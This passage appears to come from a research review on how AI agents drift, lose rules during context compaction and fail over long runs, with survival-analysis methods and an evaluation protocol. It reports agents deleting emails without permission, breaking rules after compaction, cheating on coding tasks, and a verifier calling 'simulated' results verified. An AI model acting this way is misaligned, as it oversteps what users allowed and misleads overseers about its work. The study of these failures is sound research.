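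But the models inherited a portfolio as well as a history, and a model that did nothing would still get a high score. This mattered in a version where the models had a temporary goal for 32 steps. Afterwards, most models put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the old ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero. One could separate the two influences by giving a model the drifted portfolio without the history, as Arike and colleagues did with older models. The test also starts from a large departure, so it can't show whether a slight one would grow.

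In a hospital version of the experiment, the agent sorts a queue of emergency patients. Its instructions are to put insured patients first, but messages and patient deaths push it to treat the sickest first. When given a history in which the agent had already drifted, most models recovered, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task made recovery easier. The agent can correct the queue by sorting it once, whereas the fund manager has to identify and sell many earlier purchases.

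Menon and colleagues also tested whether the newer models resist drift mainly because they rank the system prompt above a user's message. They gave the agent a profit goal in the system prompt and then an emissions goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, although it had readily adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift. The Gemini models and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user, yet they resisted drift better than Qwen in several other tests.

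A likely reason is that the two tests require different skills. In the ranking test, the model sees two explicit goals and chooses one. In an inherited history, it sees a series of past actions that appear to be its own, with no competing command from the user. It has to notice that these actions conflict with its goal, stop following the pattern and undo the results. A model can be good at resolving explicit conflicts between instructions and still fail to notice a conflict between its goal and its past actions.

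In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had each model work towards profit for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while Claude with reasoning, the GPT models and the Gemini models switched to it. Almost every run followed one goal or the other completely, so a model's own history can keep it on the old goal without any gradual drift.

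### Rules lost in a summary

Compaction can remove an instruction altogether. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request that required breaking the rule. With the full history in context, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs.

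Chen gives strong evidence that the violations happened because the rule was missing from the summary. There were no violations when the summary kept the rule, compared with a rate of 38% when it didn't. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs with a summary that lacked it, and in none once the rule was added back to the same summary. The model also obeyed the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, although that is too short to show much about very long contexts.

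To compare the effect of the summary with that of the agent, Chen had three models continue from one another's summaries. The table gives the share of runs that broke a rule, out of 15 for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4 as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

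The summariser clearly has a large effect, but so does the agent when the summary is poor. After DeepSeek's summaries, violation rates ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. Chen nonetheless concludes that the summariser causes the failure rather than the agent.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 for safety norms that models learn in training. Compaction caused no violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but it raised them by 50 points when the rule was in a user message. A system prompt is therefore safe from compaction only if the harness keeps it out of the summary.

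An inbox experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeating a lost rule may not fully restore compliance. An agent had to suggest emails to delete but wait for permission before deleting them. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. When told to continue afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. When the user repeated the rule immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 sessions. In one example, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting spam, and repeating the rule would not correct that description.

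How often summaries lose rules depends heavily on the test. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, summaries kept only 17% of the rules inserted into long histories. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries kept 81% of users' instructions in 44 real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller models and added a single rule to each history of about 100,000 tokens, often stitched together from unrelated conversations. The users' instructions in the coding sessions also included descriptions of what to build. Summaries lost only 6% of those, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

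Repeated compaction can turn these jumps into a gradual loss. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the one before it, so a lost rule rarely returns. Part of the increase may come from a changing mix of models, because some compacted much more often than others and so account for more of the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 rules per summary, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

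Task scores mostly didn't vary with the frequency of compaction, because the agents could reread their files to see what they had built. The files didn't contain the rules, so an agent could lose the rules in compaction and still score well. But losing the rules doesn't explain when agents started to cheat, because they started before the first compaction.

The remedy is simple when someone can state the rule explicitly. Chen's harness stored the rules separately and restored them after every compaction, using about 47 tokens. This eliminated violations in the main test and still allowed 99% of legitimate actions. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to find the user's rules and attach them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Neither method would necessarily help an agent that still has its rule but has begun to imitate past violations.

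## Observation: failure rates in agent runs and in a deployed coding product

If small errors compound, an agent should become more likely to fail the longer it has been running. Survival analysis, the statistical study of time until failure, describes this risk with the hazard, which is the chance that a run first fails at a given step if it hasn't failed before. Long runs fail more often even when the hazard is constant, because they contain more steps, but compounding should make the hazard rise, so that later steps are riskier than earlier ones. The hazard covers only first failures, so it can't show how an agent behaves after one, which is what the planted-error experiments measured.

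### A half-life for agents

The best-known data come from METR, a research organisation that collected 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and rated each by how long it takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every seven months.

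Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks would complete 81% of two-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. By the same calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

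Ord suggested this happens because a long task is a series of subtasks that must all succeed, and agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. This is the two-state chain with a recovery rate of zero. Humans didn't fit the pattern as well. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would predict 6% at 12 hours, but they still completed over 20%.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The reason was another researcher's analysis of METR's data, which used the Weibull curve:

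$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ the shape. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, rises over time if $k > 1$ and falls if $k < 1$. The estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. At $k = 0.6$, the hazard falls by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles. The table shows the resulting success rate for an agent.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Declining hazard ($k = 0.6$) |
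|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |

Ord was persuaded because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. The evidence for the exact curve is weaker, since METR's formula fits slightly better than the Weibull. The task lengths at which the two predict 99% success differ by a factor of 20, and Ord calls such high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain".

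### Two reports of worsening

A declining hazard seems hard to reconcile with reports that agents get worse during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four synthetic tasks, such as tracking several account balances, and analysed 10,664 runs. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal calls this a rising hazard.

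But the average includes steps after the first error, and Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered from one. That alone would lower accuracy later in the run. If an agent has a constant 1.4% chance of a first error at each of 30 steps and never recovers, its average accuracy falls from 93% over the first ten steps to 70% over the last ten. This is a relative drop of about a quarter, as in Mittal's data, with no change in the hazard.

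One of Mittal's other results is better evidence of worsening. The agent follows a hidden chain of nodes, using one tool call to find each next node. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of chains with 8 calls but only 13% of chains with 16. With a constant hazard, it would have completed about 76% of the longer chains. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 15 runs for each length, and one smaller model did better at 16 calls than at 4, but a fall from 87% to 13% is too large to be chance. Across all tasks, though, a constant-hazard curve fit best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

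Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They did 23,392 runs, about half with a standard harness and half with one that added a memory tool. With the standard harness, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a human up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. They claim that this decline is faster than geometric decay, which a constant hazard would produce.

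They support the claim with two models. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task is four times as long as a short one, the predicted completion rate is $0.758^4$, or 33%, but the model completed only 22.2% of long tasks. The table shows the average of these predictions across all ten models, counting medium, long and very long tasks as two, four and eight times as long as short ones.

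| Time a human needs | Average success | Geometric prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | starting point |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 62% |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 46% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 29% |

The averages do not support the claim. All ten models did better on the very long tasks than their geometric predictions, although GLM-4.5 Air did so by only about one percentage point. The comparison also favours the claim, because a two-hour task is at least 24 times as long as a five-minute one, and a larger ratio would lower the predictions further.

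These results don't show a declining hazard either, because each length category contains different tasks. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of that length needs 15 to 25. From the shortest to the longest category, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

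### Why a curve across tasks can mislead

Zhao (2026) explains in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the apparent conflict isn't real, because METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths and so can't show how the hazard changes within a single task.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, whatever their length. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one, so the hazard is constant in both. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 36.5% of three-hour tasks. Reading these figures as a single survival curve gives a failure risk of 50% in the first hour, 18% in the second and 11% in the third. The agent appears to become more reliable only because nearly all of its successes on longer tasks are on easy ones.

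Mixing tasks of different difficulty can also hide a rising hazard. Zhao proves that if tasks differ in difficulty by a constant factor, a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with any shape of 0.6 or more within the tasks, including shapes above 1, where the hazard rises. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range. Ord had noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper that a mixture of tasks could make the hazard appear to decline. The later argument that the shape $k$ was below 1 for every model doesn't remove the problem, because every model faced the same mixture.

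### What repeated runs add

Running the same agent twice on each task gives information about the mixture of easy and hard tasks. In the example, the agent completes half of the one-hour tasks. If they were all equally hard, it would succeed in both runs on 25% of them. Because some are easier than others, it succeeds in both runs on 41%.

That is also its success rate on a single run of a two-hour task. The match is no accident, because with a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If the hazard rises within a task, the two-hour run is riskier than two separate one-hour runs, and if the hazard falls, it is safer. In Zhao's model, the chance $m_2$ of succeeding twice on a task of length $t$ is

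$$m_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

so a comparison of the two curves gives $k$.

Zhao applied this to METR's two public data releases and found no clearly declining hazard within tasks in any of the main analyses. In the older release, the estimates for all five of the strongest models pointed to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. In the newer release, that comparison was possible for five of the strongest models, and the estimates for three of them also pointed to a rising hazard. But when Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times METR had measured rather than estimated, none of the ten strongest models in the newer release showed a clear rise.

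These estimates depend on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the beginning, the agent will do worse on them even if its hazard never rises during a run. Data that record only final success usually can't distinguish this from a rising hazard.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption in four experiments, with the analysis plans registered in advance. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and computes

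$$x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$$

repeatedly. If the current value is 2 and the next coefficients are 3 and 1, the next value is 7. A step is one such calculation. The 24-step version of each problem consists of exactly the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so a model should do equally well on those steps in both. Each experiment used 100 new problems, and the model attempted each version eight times.

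In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. There was also a drop in the other experiments.

| Experiment | Model | Steps compared | Full task lengths | Drop in runs with those steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3-8B | 1–24 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Second, ordinary sampling | Qwen3-8B | 1–24 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
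| Second, recommended sampling | Qwen3-8B | 1–24 | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| Third | Qwen3-8B | 1–24 | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Fourth | gpt-oss-20b | 1–48 | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

To find the cause, Zhao also gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values. In the third experiment, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more values made little difference for Qwen. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and most of the rest came from asking for more steps. The experiments can't show whether the difficulty is finding the right entry in a longer list or keeping a longer chain of reasoning correct.

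The hazard also rose within runs. If the hazard were constant, a run that had survived 24 steps would be as likely to survive the next 24 as it was to survive the first 24. In the first experiment, the share of runs with all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points lower than a constant hazard would imply. In the fourth, which had 96 steps, the corresponding share was 13.2 points lower. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption. It shows that the hazard rose in at least some of the problems. Earlier wrong values can't be the cause, because the comparison counts only first errors.

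When Zhao gave Qwen the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate fell to about that of a normal 24-step task. The new task had shorter lists and none of the model's earlier reasoning, so either change could explain the improvement.

These results all come from two open models doing an arithmetic task without tools. Khanal and colleagues' records contain a hint that something similar happens in agents. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that errors lead to further errors. The increase fits at least as well with long tasks being harder from the start, since accumulated errors should mostly affect later subtasks.

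### Whether one unusual action leads to another

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied how steps depend on one another in about 7,000 runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use office and software tools. A typical task takes about 20 turns of tool calls. The data contain three runs for almost every combination of 22 models and 108 tasks, so Lee could compare successes and failures of the same model on the same task. A tool counted as standard for a task if more than half of the successful runs by other model families had used it. A call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be to a non-standard tool if the previous call was also to a non-standard tool than if it was to a standard one.

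The evidence for Lee's conclusion that deviations reinforce themselves is weaker than it sounds. Using a non-standard tool is not necessarily a mistake, and an agent that opens one will often use it several times in a row. One random choice of strategy could therefore lead to several such calls without one causing the next. Successful and failed runs also used similar tools during the first half, which Lee takes as evidence of gradual drift. But an agent might equally try unusual tools because it is already stuck.

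Even if the effect is causal, it is too small to produce runaway drift by itself. If 20% of calls are non-standard after a standard call and 42.7% after a non-standard one, the overall share settles at about 26%. One call's influence shrinks to 5 percentage points two calls later and to about 1 point three calls later. For deviations to build up over a whole run, the agent would have to react to more of its history than the previous call, or to lasting changes in its environment.

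Lee estimates that if the third of runs with the least standard tool use were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. This gain doesn't require compounding, because a restart replaces a run that is going badly with an average one.

### How often agents recover

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds a third state to the two-state chain, so that a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. In its example, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. About 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps if contaminated runs cannot recover, and about 60% do if contaminated runs have a 25% chance per step of recovering.

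The paper analyses 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Claude, an AI model, read each run and traced the error to its source. In the larger of the two collections, the error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those the agents had that evidence but didn't act on it. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified.

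The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the error. Restoring a saved state from just before the error would have fixed only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated the error after the restore.

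These figures can't give a recovery rate, because the collections contain only failed runs and so leave out any in which an agent corrected its mistake and succeeded. The paper also cites a result that does include recoveries, for an early coding agent called SWE-agent. With GPT-4, its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time. After one failed edit, it still recovered more often than not, but the success rate was only 57.2%. Some of the difference may arise because difficult edits are more likely to fail repeatedly.

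Some failures came from the software around the agents. In 26 of 58 runs from one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then supplied a final answer that no agent had written. A benchmark that records only success or failure would count these as mistakes by the agents.

### A few actions decide the outcome

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) distinguish actions that change the environment, such as cancelling a booking, from those that don't, such as looking one up. They analysed runs on τ-bench, where agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers, and on SWE-bench Verified. Each additional deviation in an environment-changing action cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. Deviations in other actions had little or no effect.

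A 92% cut in the odds of success lowers an agent's chance of success from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 24% (0.32 to 1). These are the largest effects among the models tested. They partly reflect the scoring, because τ-bench grades the state of the database at the end of the run, which a wrong cancellation changes directly.

Because most of the harm comes from a few actions, the number of irreversible actions may predict failure better than the number of tool calls when estimating an intervention's effect.

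Cuadron and colleagues also tested a safeguard that removes old material from the context and makes the agent check its work before it changes anything. It raised the success rate of a Qwen3 reasoning model by 28% in relative terms on the airline tasks and by 7% on SWE-bench Verified. Because the safeguard combines several measures, the gain can't be credited to the checks alone.

### Three changes to Claude Code

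Benchmarks don't show whether small changes cause similar trouble in ordinary use. The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users complained in March and April 2026 that it had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

One was a typical per-step intervention, a line that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and to 100 words in its final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

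This shows that the original tests were too narrow. It is not evidence of compounding, because a single overall figure can't show whether the loss grew with the number of tool calls.

The caching bug is a better candidate. Claude Code normally keeps the model's past reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made earlier edits. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the software deleted even the current turn's reasoning.

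Anthropic writes that "this compounded", which is clearly true of the missing information, because longer sessions lost more reasoning compared with a normal session. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, as one would expect from an agent without a record of why it acted. Two other results make this explanation more plausible. In Pai and Xian's hash experiment, success collapsed without the earlier reasoning, and Mittal's agents' success fell faster with task length when they were given only a shortened history. But Anthropic gives no error rates by turn, so we don't know how large the effect on behaviour was or how it grew. Deleting nearly all past reasoning is also a large change to the input, so the case is weak evidence about small interventions.

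The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour and because an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. A test with many turns would also have missed it unless it included an idle period that long.

The remaining change, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays. Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly worse results, which it accepted in exchange for speed until users objected. This was a misjudged trade-off and provides no evidence of compounding. Because the three changes reached different users at different times, the complaints together looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Their timing therefore can't be used to measure drift within sessions.

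## How to measure long-horizon stability

Suppose a developer has a steering vector that makes a coding agent write shorter messages. The vector does well in single-turn tests, but the agent's tasks can take up to 1,000 tool calls. An evaluator could take the six steps below to find out whether the vector makes long runs worse and whether the harm grows. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but usually on short outputs or unmodified models.

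| Step | Purpose | Main quantity | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run both models on the same tasks, with repeats and controls | Rule out chance and generic disruption | Difference in outcome, next to the difference between two sets of reference runs | Tried on steered models and coding agents |
| 2. Compare predictions on both models' text | See whether the intervention leads to contexts where it has more effect | Mean and upper quantiles of total variation, and the ratio between the two kinds of text | Tried on small and compressed models |
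| 3. Score behaviour at fixed checkpoints | Tell drift from a constant offset | Difference from the reference model at each checkpoint | Tried in conversations; comparing growth curves is mostly a proposal |
| 4. Switch the intervention on and off | See what persists without it | Share of the effect that remains | Tried within single answers; a proposal for agents |
| 5. Insert a deviation | Measure recovery without waiting for a mistake | Chance per step of returning to normal | Tried on unmodified agents; a proposal for interventions |
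| 6. Run the same task at two lengths | See whether a longer task makes the same steps harder | Success on the steps that both versions share | Tried on unmodified models doing arithmetic |

### Repeats and controls

Two runs of an unchanged agent often end differently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve setups ten times each on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In two runs on the same bug, the agent wrote "Let me search" in the first and "Let me check" in the second. Its first tool calls then differed, and only the second run fixed the bug. This happened even with greedy decoding, because of small numerical differences between runs.

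The evaluator therefore needs two separate sets of reference runs, and the difference between them is the noise floor. The standard deviation in these tests was typically 1.5 points, so two single scores for the same agent will differ by up to about 4 points 95% of the time. When one model replaces another in an agent, *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts a change as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeats. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates the noise from three runs of each baseline. Three runs are better than one, but the true standard deviation could still plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

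Controls show whether any change of the same size would have had the same effect. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared 109 steering settings with three kinds of control: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from examples with randomly swapped labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated predictions by the same KL divergence. The real vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the shifts from all three controls were near zero.

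Control vectors made from random directions or swapped labels have weaknesses. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) point out in *SteerCheck* that random directions are almost perpendicular to the target, so they cover only a narrow range of alternatives. Vectors with swapped labels often still point partly towards the target. A random vector can also change the behaviour being measured. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction shifted it by 6.6 and 7.8 points at two of the stronger settings. The evaluator should therefore use many random vectors and also keep runs with no vector.

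The natural control for a system prompt is a neutral prompt of the same length in the same position. Fine-tuning has no equally obvious control, but one proposal is to train a second copy of the model for the same number of updates on the reference model's own answers.

The evaluator should also fix the strength and layer before the final test. Raj chose settings that lowered scores by at most 1 percentage point on each of three capability tests, then tried them on new questions. Of these 24 settings, 9 still met both the behaviour and capability criteria. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. Some of the failures at the 1-point limit may be statistical noise, since the criterion required near certainty that the loss was within the limit.

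### Divergence on both models' text

In the second step, the evaluator collects text from each model and has both models predict every token in it. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that using fixed text separates the effect of the change from the effect of a different context.

Write $d_{\text{ref}}$ for the average total variation on the reference model's text and $d_{\text{own}}$ for the average on the changed model's text. Their ratio is

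$$R = \frac{d_{\text{own}}}{d_{\text{ref}}}$$

If $R$ is 1.5, a test on the reference model's text finds only two thirds of the divergence that occurs in use. The excess-error measure in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* uses a similar comparison, and *RATIO* (2026) compares a compressed model with the original on both kinds of text. $R$ must also be calculated for the controls, since any change in the text could alter it. A rise in $R$ over the run would suggest feedback. An $R$ near 1 doesn't rule out lasting harm from a mistake that neither model repairs.

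Total variation is easier to interpret than KL divergence. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured both on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions at which the most probable token changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation, so a total variation of 0.02 would mean about 21 changed choices per 1,000 tokens under greedy decoding. Felicio also used each measure to judge which of two copies, from different models and texts, had changed more. The judgment was wrong in 11% of cases with KL divergence and 1% with total variation.

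The factor of 1.05 may not hold for steering. Felicio found that compression widens the gap between the top two tokens about as often as it narrows it, whereas a steering vector can push the gap in one direction throughout. In the earlier three-token example, steering produced a total variation of 0.05 without changing the most probable token.

If the evaluator also reports KL divergence, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) gives a less noisy estimator. At each position, it sums over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the token the model sampled.

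An average can hide the few positions that matter, so the evaluator should also report the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles and where the large values occur. In *Sparse but Critical*, divergence was highest near the start of an answer and rose again slightly near the end. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found the largest differences between a compressed model and the original at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning. For an agent, we propose also sampling the next tool call from both models in the same state and counting how often the action differs in a way that matters.

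### The shape of growth

The third step needs checkpoints fixed in advance, for example at 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 tool calls. The score at each checkpoint should describe behaviour near that point, such as the share of the last 20 calls that broke a rule, because a running total would grow even if the agent broke rules at a constant rate. The evaluator should also account for runs that have already ended, because the runs still going at call 1,000 may involve unusual tasks.

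The table gives four invented patterns, as differences from the reference model in percentage points.

| Pattern | 30 calls | 100 calls | 300 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Levelling off | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| Linear | 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 20 |
| Accelerating | 0.3 | 2.0 | 10 | 63 |

At 100 calls, all four curves are practically the same. An evaluator can choose between them by fitting each one to the earlier checkpoints and seeing which best predicts the last. With so few points, several curves will often fit, and the evaluator should then report all of them. Dongre and colleagues instead regressed the change in divergence on its current level. As the earlier calculation showed, independent noise alone gives that regression a slope of −1, so evaluators who use it should also run it on simulated noise.

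Tests with long contexts can reveal effects that short-context tests miss. For example, when given long coding sessions as context, some of the 23 models tested in *ContextEcho* (2026) broke formatting rules and wrote longer outputs. Others, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no drift.

### Switching the intervention on and off

To separate the vector's direct effect from any effect that persists after it is turned off, the evaluator can run the agent with the vector on throughout, on only in the first half, on only in the second half, and off throughout. Suppose the agent breaks a formatting rule in 4% of its later calls when the vector is off throughout and 12% when it is on throughout. The table shows the rates to expect if the increase comes entirely from the direct effect or entirely from the persistent one.

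| Calls 1–500 | Calls 501–1,000 | Violations in the second half if the effect is direct | Violations if the effect comes from the first half's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 4% | 4% |
| On | On | 12% | 12% |
| On | Off | 4% | 12% |
| Off | On | 12% | 4% |

Real results will probably fall between the two. If keeping the vector on throughout causes more harm than the harms of the two halves added together, the history and the continuing intervention reinforce each other.

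Zhu and Zhu's brief steering experiment is the closest existing test, but it doesn't establish whether the effect persists through the text or the cache. To separate the two, an evaluator can switch the vector off, then continue one copy of the run with the altered cache and another with a cache rebuilt from the text. Any consistent difference between the two copies comes from the cache. Vitenko's replays suggest that this difference would be small for at least one vector.

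Turning the vector on for a single call shows how quickly its effect fades. If the effects of separate calls simply add up, their sum predicts the effect of leaving the vector on. An observed effect much larger than predicted would be direct evidence of compounding. But one call's effect may be too small to measure without thousands of runs, so this test is most practical for strong interventions.

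### Recovery from an inserted error

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, show how to insert a deviation and track its effects. Their agent, based on Qwen3-14B, did household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation. A quarter of the way through a task, the harness showed the agent an observation from two actions earlier as if it were current. The harness then split the run into two copies with identical histories. The agent continued directly in one copy and looked around again before continuing in the other.

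On 106 tasks, looking again immediately after the stale observation turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The net gain was 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 16.0. When the observation was correct, looking again rescued 2 runs and harmed 6. An average alone would not show most of these changes, so the evaluator should count rescues and harms separately.

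An evaluator can test an intervention by starting the changed model and the reference model from the same broken state. *AndroidFlux* (2026) starts 18 phone-operating agents this way, restoring both the phone and the earlier actions to the point of an error. The recovery rate is the number of returns to normal divided by the number of steps spent off track. A return should count only if it lasts for a set number of steps, because several of Serval's runs recovered and then lost count again.

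The test also needs a control that interrupts the agent without giving it new information. In another set of tasks, Xiao and colleagues had the agent look around again four actions after the stale observation, which raised success by 13.4 points. The same action with its result hidden raised success by 10.4 points. Most of the gain therefore didn't require the new information, but an evaluator without this control would have attributed the whole gain to it.

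Ordinary logs are a weaker substitute. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that, in 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), agents responded to an error signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful coding runs and 37% of failed ones. Recovery is correlated with success, but easy tasks could make both more likely.

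### The same task at two lengths

The sixth step is to run Zhao's paired-length test on both models. If success on the shared steps drops by 10 points in the long version for the reference model and by 25 for the changed model, the intervention accounts for the extra 15 points. Each version needs several runs because this difference is calculated from four noisy scores.

Stopping the long task after the shared steps, as Zhao did, separates the effect of longer instructions from that of a longer run.

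### Survival curves and runs that stop early

A survival curve gives the share of runs that have not yet failed after each step. It is built from the hazard at each step, $\lambda_l$:

$$S(j) = \prod_{l=1}^{j}(1-\lambda_l)$$

Some runs stop before they fail, perhaps because the evaluator limited the number of calls. Statisticians call these runs censored. They count towards the hazard estimate until they stop, but not afterwards.

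Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail within the first 50 calls, 30 stop at call 50 because they reach a cost limit, and 12 of the remaining 60 fail by call 100. The estimated survival to call 100 is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. Counting the 30 stopped runs as successes would give 78%, and discarding them would give 69%.

The 72% estimate is valid only if stopping a run is unrelated to its risk of failure. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) states this condition as independence between the failure time and the censoring time, given the case's known characteristics. An agent that reaches the cost limit because it keeps repeating the same steps violates this condition. Survival would be 48% if all 30 stopped runs would have failed, and 78% if none would have. Reporting these two limits is safer than reporting 72% alone.

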